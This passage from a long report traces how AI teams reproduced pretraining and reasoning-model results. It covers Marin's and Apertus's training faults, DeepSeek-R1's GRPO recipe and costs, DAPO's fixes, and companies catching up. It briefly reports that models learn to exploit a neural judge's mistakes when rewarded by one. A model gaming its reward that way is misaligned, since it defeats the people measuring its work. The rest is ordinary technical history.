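Cottier had assumed about three for a typical project and two for one of the best laboratories. Hugging Face's figure is lower, even with more than a hundred trials and a restart. The comparison makes the company look somewhat better than it should, because it started with a working recipe from SmolLM2 and because 11 trillion tokens is a very long final run for such a small model.

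Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, publishes its experiments as they happen, including the mistakes. About 2.7 trillion tokens into training its first model, which has 8 billion parameters, the team discovered that it was using a setting from Llama 2 when it should have used Llama 3's. Training had been fairly stable, so the loss had not revealed the error. The team also reports that an engineer set up a running average of the model's weights backwards, which made early test results misleading.

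The next model, with 32 billion parameters, had subtler faults. Near the end of training, the team lowered the learning rate and mixed in better text. Marin reports that the model then scored about 22 points below its weakest rival on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because test questions had leaked into the training text. Such a leak usually raises a score, but the leaked questions were formatted differently from the test, and the model became worse at the test's format. The engineers had already corrected the code that prepared the data, but an old copy of the dataset was still stored on the cluster.

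They also found a fault in the shuffle. To save memory, the program worked out which passage to read next with a formula:

passage = (a × x + b) mod N

Here x counts upwards from zero, N is the number of passages, and a and b are fixed. If a and N share no factor, the program reads every passage exactly once, but the order may be far from random, and with a = 1 it is just the original order. The team became suspicious when the training loss jumped to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate test text did not change. It changed the shuffle, cleaned the mathematics data and repeated the whole final stage. The discarded attempt had used 1.07 trillion tokens, about a seventh of what the project processed in its main stages.

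### When small runs mislead

*Training Marin 32B* (2025), which the Marin team wrote for the blog of Google, its chip supplier, reports that one person kept Marin's larger run going on most days. In the summer of 2025, the rest of the team was a few doctoral students who also had dissertations to write. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the finished model took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, nearly four times as many as GPT-3.

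Marin's training loss jumped far more often than it had with the 8-billion-parameter model. Some outsiders the team consulted said the run was doomed, while others, including people the team trusted, thought the jumps were harmless as long as the loss recovered quickly. The team thanks several experts for advice on the jumps, among them Alec Radford, who had worked on OpenAI's early GPT models. If experienced people share a sense of which jumps are dangerous, it did not lead them to agree in this case.

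After about 70,000 steps the jumps got worse, and at 80,000 the team could no longer control them. The engineer had tightened gradient clipping, limited the size of each update and skipped suspicious steps, a method borrowed from the Allen Institute's open Olmo models. Rebuilding the optimiser's records helped for a few thousand steps. A different optimiser looked promising but then failed.

The cure was a small change to attention. To decide how strongly one token should affect another, the model computes a score:

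score = (q · k) ÷ √d

where q and k are lists of d numbers, one computed from each token. If the numbers in both lists grow during training, the scores can become extremely large. QK-Norm, as engineers call the change, rescales q and k to a standard size before multiplying them. The team added it at step 80,000 without starting again. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the jumps stopped.

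Other groups, including the Olmo team and Google DeepMind, had already reported that QK-Norm helps. Marin's engineers knew this. "We just thought it wasn't a necessary idea, not for us," Marin admits. They had some grounds for this, because their 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had both been stable without it, and Meta seemed to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it too.

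The Apertus team used QK-Norm from the start. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that the team's 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about twenty times GPT-3's compute, without a major jump in the loss. The team also used a different optimiser, clipped almost every gradient and set a peak learning rate of 0.00001, compared with Marin's 0.0007, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of QK-Norm.

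The Apertus team now suspects that its learning rate was too low. Lowering the rate near the end of training noticeably improved the models in small experiments and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, but hardly affected the 70-billion-parameter one. The schedule left no time to work out how the best rate changes with model size. Unlike Marin, whose settings led to an obvious emergency, the Apertus team may have lost some quality and cannot say how much.

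The Apertus team also failed with a faster 8-bit number format, although Hugging Face lists DeepSeek-V3 among models trained in such a format. When the team switched to one late in its run, training sped up by about 26%, but after 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply and the engineers had to switch back. Again, they could not tell from someone else's success whether the method would suit their model.

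Argonne's largest attempt, an 80-billion-parameter model on 512 machines, went worse. To choose a learning rate, the laboratory used a short test that Foreman describes, in which engineers raise the rate until training fails and then pick one safely below that. With three different optimisers, the run failed at steps 5, 9 and 14, and one of these failures wasted about 6,100 machine-hours. Foreman blames a limit of the 16-bit number format in a model that wide. He recommends clipping and a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero. In August 2026 he still listed the 80-billion run as failed, though Argonne had finished a 2-billion-parameter model and had two 20-billion runs under way.

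Small runs can still predict the loss of much larger ones. In 2026 the Marin team published its forecasts before training. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, small experiments predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using a 300th of its compute. Percy Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports a similar exercise with a 129-billion-parameter model that uses only 16 billion parameters on each token. Its loss was lower than the forecast of 2.252. By then the team had adopted QK-Norm. Once a recipe is stable, its loss seems to scale predictably. The surprises in these accounts came from instability, storage and bugs that appeared only in long runs or large models.

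### Whether a fix was already on record

The table gives each team's worst problem, judged by the time or computing it cost or the work it caused.

| Project | Team | Hardware | Worst problem | How they found it | Earlier record of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reka, 21B | Start-up with former Google staff | Rented clusters | Machines failing every few hours | In use | Little; each cluster needed its own repairs |
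| Imbue, 70B | Small start-up team | 4,088 H100s | Network wired as eight separate parts | Checked the wiring list | None; specific to the site |
| SmolLM3, 3B | Makers of several earlier models | 384 H100s | Identical random seeds | Compared it with an older model | A related fault in GLM-130B |
| Marin, 32B | One full-time engineer; team had trained an 8B model | Google's TPU chips | Jumps in the loss | Visible in the loss | Yes, and the team knew of it |
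| Apertus, 70B | Core team of 17, about 70 others; the centre's first run at this scale | Up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200s | Crashes from a fault in Linux | Traced the crashes to the operating system | Yes, a patch from 2022 |
| AuroraGPT, 80B | National laboratory; had trained 2B models | 512 machines with Intel chips | Failure within 14 steps | Gradients became infinite | Partly; Meta had used clipping on OPT |

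Later teams met problems that others had documented, but usually for ordinary reasons. The Linux fault is the simplest example. Someone had reported and patched it in 2022, but Coles and colleagues explain that the newest version of Linux approved for their supercomputer still contained it, so they had to build the correction into Nvidia's driver. More experience would not have put the patch on the machine sooner. Marin's test questions leaked for a different reason, which was that the team had written the correction itself but missed an old copy.

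Marin's trouble with QK-Norm is better evidence of tacit knowledge. The engineers had read the fix, which fit in one sentence, but had no reliable way to judge whether the warning applied to them. Anyone who trains a large model can find dozens of such warnings and has no time to act on them all. An experienced engineer may be better at spotting the ones that matter, as Tay believed he was. However, the experts Marin consulted disagreed, and a test at the right size might have answered the question without any special judgement. The first lesson Marin lists is that it should have run that test earlier.

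Marin's engineers adopted one known safeguard only after running into trouble without it. Late in the 8-billion-parameter project, the training loss crept upward whenever the learning rate became very low. The engineers reset the optimiser and changed other settings without success, then measured every part of the model and found that the numbers in its last layer were growing out of control. Adding a small penalty called z-loss fixed the problem. Olmo 2's makers were already using z-loss, but Marin's engineers had left it out for simplicity. After this episode they made it their default, and they used it from the start in the larger model.

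Experience also seems to speed up diagnosis. At Hugging Face, someone's old memory helped identify the shuffling fault, and the checkpoints of an earlier model revealed the seed bug. Only the memory was tacit knowledge, since the company could give the checkpoints to a stranger. The engineers got from the checkpoints to the bug by following a rule that both Hugging Face and Imbue state outright, which is to change one thing at a time. They had tested nearly everything else separately, so few possible causes remained. Argonne does something similar with outside software, running the same 50 steps after each update and checking that the results match exactly. Foreman counted 46 updates in seven weeks.

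Reka broke this rule because it could not afford the trials. It substituted experience for computing power, which is the trade-off in Cottier's cost model.

### Who writes these accounts

None of these teams was new to the work. Reka's team had come from places like Google, Hugging Face's had years of practice, and Marin's lone engineer could draw on an earlier model and on experts. Their accounts are therefore weak evidence of how complete beginners would do with the same documents.

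These teams also had reasons to tell a good story. A start-up that describes how a few people overcame terrible hardware attracts recruits and customers. The Marin post on Google's blog calls Google's chips "completely reliable", but Google had provided them. Tay praised the same chips after leaving Google, which makes the claim more believable, though *Returning to Google DeepMind* records that he went back after a year and a half.

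Few of these accounts cover abandoned work. Argonne's 80-billion-parameter run and Marin's discarded final stage are exceptions, and both come from projects with a public mission. Hugging Face claims that many projects failed because nobody needed the model, rather than because of bad settings or faulty code, but it names no cases.

### Playbooks and software

Hugging Face's playbook is much closer to a manual than the logbooks of 2022 were. It explains each of the team's choices, gives the settings and shows the two lines of code that fixed the seeds. Imbue released its programs for checking machines along with its account. According to Imbue, Jonathan Frankle, then chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, said of this material that plenty of model weights were available but "Nobody's released this."

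Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher with a single machine reproduced the main stages of post-training within weeks, mostly by following the published SmolLM3 recipe, though post-training is a smaller job than pretraining and the researcher may well have been skilled already.

Full releases also let one team check its work against another's. Because the Allen Institute had published Olmo 2's training data and the code for loading it, the Apertus team could train its own design on the exact text from the first 20,000 steps of Olmo 2's training. It reached the same loss with 30% to 46% fewer tokens. Marin copied the dimensions of its 32-billion-parameter model from Olmo 2, then beat that model on 32 of 42 tests, according to Google Open Source Blog. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute released a month after Marin's model, won about as many of the comparisons overall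 as Marin's model did and was clearly better at mathematics and coding. Marin's single engineer thus came close on general tests to what the post describes as a much larger team, partly by building on that team's earlier work.

The most complete way to pass on a fix is to put it in software that everyone uses. While training Apertus, engineers found that network congestion was delaying small control messages, and they corrected the open-source library responsible. Teams that install version 2.2 or later of the library get the fix without needing to know about the problem. Argonne's software can now restart a stalled run by itself. In May 2026, a job stopped after 37 steps without an error message. After half an hour with no output, the program shut the job down, replaced one machine without determining whether it had caused the stall, and resumed training.

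Coles and colleagues are trying to build expert judgement into a tool that turns many hardware measurements into a simple score of how well a job is using its chips. The score gives beginners a rough indication, but the team says it does not replace a detailed study by an expert before an expensive run.

Even Hugging Face, which wrote the longest playbook, does not think reading is enough. It calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and advises teams to build a new model every two or three months, because those that train more often improve faster. It also thinks that two or three people with enough chips could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. Both opinions can be right if a few experienced people can do what once took a large team.

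Foreman divides Argonne's lessons into two groups. The lessons about exact repeat tests, regular evaluation and spare machines apply anywhere. But for each machine, model or software version, engineers must work out again how to tune the network, whether to use certain compiler features, and how to keep an optimiser stable near the limits of its number format.

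## How quickly reasoning models were reproduced

By 2024 many teams had practised pretraining, but reasoning models depend on a newer technique, large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI was the first company to show that it worked, and told its rivals little about how it had done so.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) outlines the method. The model writes a chain of thought, a long stretch of working in ordinary language, before it answers. Reinforcement learning improves this working, teaching the model to catch its mistakes and try another approach when one fails. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Two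 charts show the score rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question.

OpenAI's announcement leaves out the training algorithm, the rewards, the practice problems, the starting model and the amount of compute. The company published a few complete chains of thought but hid the rest from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one of several reasons. Three of the researchers gave a talk on OpenAI's forum that October, and the published summary of the talk is no more specific.

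OpenAI did not disclose much of what it knew, but rivals had learned that the approach worked and that more computing improved it. DeepMind and Google had lacked that kind of conviction before GPT-3. The research group Epoch AI describes such cases in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) as "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough persuades others to work on the same thing.

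### The first followers

| Released | Model | Developer | Days after o1-preview | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 | Use through a website |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 77 | Weights |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 | Use of an experimental version |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 130 | A technical report |
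| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | Weights and a paper |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also puts R1 130 days behind, counting from the day a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high on a combined index of tests to the day R1's weights became public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so OpenAI's real lead was probably longer.

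The lag varies by test. According to DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50.0% on AIME, above the 44.6% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 54.5%, far below o1-preview's 73.3%. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above the 79.2% scored by the December 2024 version of o1, but its 71.5% on GPQA Diamond was still a little below o1-preview's score. R1 was also much weaker than o1 at recalling facts, scoring 30.1% on a test where o1 scored 47.0%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics would not be expected to close a gap in factual recall that large.

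Four months is short compared with the seven DeepMind took to surpass GPT-3 and the 23 Meta took to copy it. But the followers had an easier job, since they already had large pretrained models and only needed to add a stage of training. DeepSeek also had a head start on the method, because its researchers had published the algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1.

### How DeepSeek built R1

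R1 starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. V3's technical report is unusually open about the engineering. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, and wrote a schedule called DualPipe that keeps chips computing while they exchange data. The company reported no loss jump that it could not recover from and no return to an earlier checkpoint, a great contrast with Meta's OPT-175B. Counting only the parameters in use, the usual rule gives:

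6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about ten times GPT-3's training compute.

DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no worked examples. It prompted the model only to reason and then give an answer. A program compared answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran the model's code on test cases. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for using the right format. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge the answers, because a model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes instead of solving the problem.

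The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so:

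- each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73
- each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58

Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If six of the eight answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so right answers count for more when they are rarer. If all eight had been right or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

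An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, typically as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer should do. GRPO saves that expense by using the group's average. It keeps PPO's safeguard against sudden changes. The program tries to maximise:

average of min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage) − β × drift

The ratio is the new probability of an answer, or of one token in it, divided by the old probability. Clipping limits how much the training objective can improve when the ratio moves outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. At the common setting of ε = 0.2, raising a probability of 0.5 beyond 0.6 in one round doesn't improve the objective further. Drift measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

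R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

To fix this, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on several thousand readable examples, made largely from R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and V3 had tidied up.
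2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the result to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 on writing and other subjects, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, which also covered helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek's paper also describes two approaches that failed. The first was to reward each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. The team found it hard to define a step, to judge whether a step was right, and to stop the model from exploiting the judge. The second was a tree search like the one Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go. There are vastly more ways to continue a text than moves in a Go position, and the team could not train a good enough model to guide the search. DeepSeek cautioned that these failures did not prove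 either method unworkable. People usually learn what is not worth trying by working alongside experts, but the paper set down some of this knowledge in about a page.

### What R1 cost

DeepSeek added cost figures in a revised version of its paper, which the journal *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek calculated them by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip.

| Work | Chip-hours | Cost |
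|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The R1-Zero run took 198 hours on 512 chips. The table leaves out salaries, preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model and, most importantly, the pretraining of V3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. By that figure, pretraining took about 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost over $5 million at the same price.

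Ten runs like R1-Zero's would have cost about $2 million, so a company that already had a model like V3 could afford to fail repeatedly. Cottier's cost model represents inexperience mainly as extra attempts, which were cheap in this case. That may explain much of the difference between R1's four-month delay and the longer delays after GPT-3.

Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute, including pretraining, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and makes what it calls a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. The guess assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. If it is roughly right, DeepSeek matched o1 on many tests with about a tenth of the compute, perhaps with some help from training on American models' outputs, as OpenAI has alleged. A later developer also starts with better methods and with proof that the effort is worthwhile.

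### The second round of copying

DeepSeek published R1's method, weights and main results, but not its training data or code. This let outsiders roughly test whether the published method was enough to reproduce the results. If it was, other teams should have been able to repeat the reinforcement learning and get similar scores.

The basic effect was easy to reproduce. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, announced TinyZero. They trained small models on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to check and revise its attempts for less than $30. But the game is a narrow task, so this cheap success is weak evidence about general reasoning.

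Hugging Face started Open-R1 in the same month to rebuild the missing data and code. It began by collecting R1's answers to many mathematics problems and training smaller models on them. This supplied the missing examples, but copying a model's answers is much easier than reproducing the training that created them. DeepSeek had compared both methods on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which scored 72.6% on AIME when trained on R1's answers and 47.0% when trained by reinforcement learning alone.

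That second figure became the target for teams that wanted to test the recipe. Open-Reasoner-Zero, by researchers at the Chinese start-up StepFun and Tsinghua University, reached about the same level in early 2025 from the same base model, with about a tenth of the training steps. The team used PPO instead of GRPO and set its λ parameter to 1.0. This parameter controls how much the program relies on the final result of an answer instead of the second model's guesses along the way. DeepSeek's revised paper later reported that, on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most free PPO software, but nearly caught up at 1.0. Here the codified knowledge was an obstacle, because anyone who trusted the default got a poor result and might have blamed the algorithm.

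### Where DAPO's missing points came from

The most informative attempt came from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also started from Qwen2.5-32B. Their first run used plain GRPO and scored 30% on AIME, 17 points below DeepSeek's result. They noted that other groups had run into similar trouble and suggested that DeepSeek's paper might have omitted critical details. They then added fixes one at a time.

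| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + penalise answers gradually as they approach the limit | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + replace questions that every attempt got right or wrong | 50 |
| DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 47 |

Two of the fixes concern answer length. Plain GRPO penalized any answer that ran past the limit, even if the reasoning was sound, which gave the model misleading feedback. Yu and colleagues first excluded such answers from training, then added a penalty that grows gradually over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

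Yu and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2, because the model's answers to a question were becoming almost identical, which left it little to learn from. With the upper limit at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 can in effect rise to 1. Unusual ideas therefore gain probability slowly, and common ones take over.

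The change in weighting corrected a side effect of averaging in plain GRPO, which gives each answer the same total weight. A token in a 10,000-token answer therefore counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer, so the model learned too little from good long answers and was not penalized enough for rambling ones.

The last fix dealt with the zero advantages in the GRPO example. As the model improved, it answered more of the questions correctly on every attempt, and it learned nothing from those questions. The program now keeps drawing questions until it has filled the batch with ones that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This fix brought the largest gain, eight points, although the size of each gain depends on the order in which the team added the fixes.

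The final three-point lead over DeepSeek means little. It equals less than one problem on the 2024 AIME, which had 30, and Yu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, while DeepSeek's run also included code and science. But the rise from 30 to 50 points equals six problems, and luck is unlikely to explain it because the team averaged its scores over 32 attempts at the whole exam.

DeepSeek's revised paper gives settings that the first version left out, so it is possible to check whether some of the missing details were tacit or merely unpublished. Both teams generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 groups for training, so batch size was not the problem. But DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens for each answer, while Yu and colleagues allowed 20,480. DeepSeek's model would have hit the limit less often, so DeepSeek may never have needed the two length fixes.

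The clipping limit is the clearest case of knowledge that was undisclosed rather than tacit. DeepSeek's revised paper gives an ε of 10 for R1, which lets a probability rise elevenfold in one round, and says that this setting "plays a crucial role". It credits one researcher with the idea of clipping so loosely. Yu and colleagues had found the same problem and also loosened the limit, though by much less. DeepSeek's engineers evidently learned that the setting mattered, and they could have shared this by publishing a single number. DeepSeek may have held it back on purpose or just left it out of a short paper.

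The other fixes can also each be written in a line or two. Yu and colleagues released their code and 17,000 training problems with the paper. They published on 17 March 2025, 56 days after R1, so a strong team needed less than two months to replace what was missing.

Finding the faults still took skill. Yu and colleagues wrote that even after careful analysis, "the actual results frequently diverge from the anticipated trajectory". They monitored the length of the answers, the rewards and the variety of the model's output for signs of trouble, and found that the reward on the training problems did little to predict the score on new ones. The list of fixes does not teach an engineer to tell from those curves which part of the system is failing. This skill may have saved the team weeks, but they did not have to get it from DeepSeek.

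The experiment also has a gap, because Yu and colleagues, like the Open-Reasoner-Zero team, started with a base model that Alibaba had already pretrained and so relied on whatever skill had gone into making it. The choice of base model matters a lot. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Outsiders who wanted to do every stage themselves took longer. In a list of key research models in *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) gives Olmo 3 as the first fully open one built for reasoning. It came out in November 2025, 14 months after o1-preview.

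### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

In pretraining, engineers can use small runs to forecast large ones. Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, complained in October 2025 that reinforcement learning was still "more art than science", and set out to change that. They fitted this curve to the early part of a run:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the score approaches, C is the computing used so far, and C_mid is the amount needed for half of the possible gain. B sets how steeply the score rises. For example, if a model starts at 0.2 with a ceiling of 0.6, it reaches 0.4 at C_mid. If B is 1, it reaches 0.5 at three times C_mid.

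Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000. They also used it to compare parts of the training recipe, and found that some popular choices, including how to average over tokens and how to penalise length, mostly changed how fast a model improved and had little effect on its ceiling. This casts some doubt on how much DAPO's smaller fixes would have mattered in a longer run, since Yu and colleagues compared single scores, not ceilings.

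In large-scale reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the answers and another trains the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO's ratio depends on those probabilities, so small mismatches distort the training. An obscure change, doing the last layer's arithmetic in a 32-bit format, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The Chinese company MiniMax had already found and published this fix. Khatri and colleagues built their whole recipe from existing methods, and its ceiling was higher than those of the DeepSeek, DAPO, Mistral and MiniMax recipes they tested.

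The study used more than 400,000 chip-hours, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used for the R1-Zero and R1 runs, and its chips were newer. Any university can use the results, though few could have afforded to run the study.

Shen, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) that a run has to be very long before its ceiling becomes clear, so a team with a small budget cannot forecast the ceiling reliably. However, the researchers could use a model's pretraining loss to predict its score after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. If that holds for larger models, a team that is good at pretraining has already done part of the work of building a reasoning model.

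Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts up to nearly twice the compute used for fitting. Predictions for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. The best type of curve also varied. A model trained on mathematics alone kept improving roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. The two types of curve were almost indistinguishable early in training, so the team could not have known from the fit alone which to trust.

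The training itself had become routine by then. Cheng and colleagues, four researchers at Berkeley, used the same free software and learning rate as Yu and colleagues had 19 months earlier, and also used 512 questions per step with 16 answers to each.

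## Compute, staff and results across companies that tried to catch up

A company that wants to compete with OpenAI has to manage every stage of building a model itself, and do it again each time its rivals improve, whereas the teams that repeated DeepSeek's reinforcement learning started from a base model someone else had trained. If tacit skill is the main barrier, start-ups led by veterans should move fast and rich newcomers should struggle, but if compute matters most, results should follow spending regardless of how experienced the staff are.

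### Start-ups founded by veterans

Anthropic looks like the clearest case of staff taking their skills to a new company. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, including Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research. The model it announced that December beat the original GPT-3 in the HELM tests, but so did the model from AI21 Labs, which had no founders from OpenAI.

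Anthropic took longer to match GPT-4. In an interview published as *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the investor Alessio Fanelli said that Claude had reached the level of GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, although Anthropic's founders had not been away from OpenAI for long. If he was right, what people learn at a leading laboratory soon goes out of date. But by the time the interview appeared, Anthropic had released Claude 3 Opus, a year after GPT-4 came out. By Anthropic's own figures, Opus beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

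On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on the index that Raschka uses. Anthropic had also spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Even if the rumour is true, either Anthropic's experienced staff or its large supply of chips could explain the speed.

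Mistral, a Paris start-up, began in April 2023. Its co-founder Arthur Mensch had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind, and the other two founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta. Five months later, Mistral released a 7-billion-parameter model that, in its own tests, beat a Meta model almost twice as large. Fanelli cited this as an example of people bringing "unique knowledge" with them. A model of that size is cheap to train, though, and Mistral has fallen behind as models have grown. In Amazon (2026), a comparison of a dozen models, Mistral Large 4 solved 39% of a set of private programming tasks, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 85%.

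Elon Musk's xAI had both experienced researchers and a large amount of compute. It started in 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google, released its first model that November, and within another year had built a cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis. But Epoch AI thinks its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models were probably inefficient for their size. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, puts xAI in a second tier with Google, below OpenAI and Anthropic.

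### Meta before and after its hiring drive

Meta had compute and experience from training OPT and three generations of Llama. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best proprietary model when it was released in July 2024.

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models in April 2025, and they disappointed many users. A version tuned for conversation had placed high in a popular ranking, but the version Meta released ranked far lower. Meta then shelved Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which had nearly two trillion parameters. Epoch AI mentions reports that the company had discussed abandoning it for a closed model.

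Neither explanation easily accounts for this failure, because Meta had both money and experience. The skill explanation could still hold if the skilled people had left. Most of the researchers who wrote the original LLaMA paper had gone by 2025, some of them to found Mistral. But a company with very good engineers can also choose a bad design or rush a release.

In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, often by offering very high pay. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had worked on GPT-4 at OpenAI.

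On 7 April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the results of this hiring spree remained to be seen. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the group's first model the next day, about ten months after the hiring began. By September Muse Spark 1.3 was third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reproduces the announcement). In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which Lambert places behind only Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

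Meta changed its staff and then recovered within 16 months, which is about the best evidence in any of these cases for knowledge carried by people. Compute alone does not explain the recovery, because Meta had plenty of it when Llama 4 failed. But compute probably accounts for part of the improvement, since the Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling Muse Wonder "much larger" than its predecessors. The recruits may have brought secrets as well as skill. The ten months before Muse Spark fit either explanation, because even with a secret, Meta would have needed months to prepare and train a model.

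### Amazon, the rich latecomer

Amazon, which runs the world's largest cloud-computing business, launched its Nova models in December 2024. *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan* (Goldman, 2024) describes nearly two years of earlier speculation about whether the company would compete at all. Amazon (2025) promoted the next generation, Nova 2, mainly on value for money. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters. Raschka puts Ergo 175 days behind the proprietary frontier at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released four weeks earlier by the Chinese start-up Moonshot, was 64 days behind.

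Amazon tested models from most of these companies on DeepSWE, a public set of programming tasks, and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training data.

| Developer | Model | DeepSWE (%) | Amazon's private tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| Amazon | Ergo | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 58.6 |
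| Zhipu | GLM 5.3 | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | 56.6 | 28.1 |
| Reflection | Beam | 42.0 | 26.4 |

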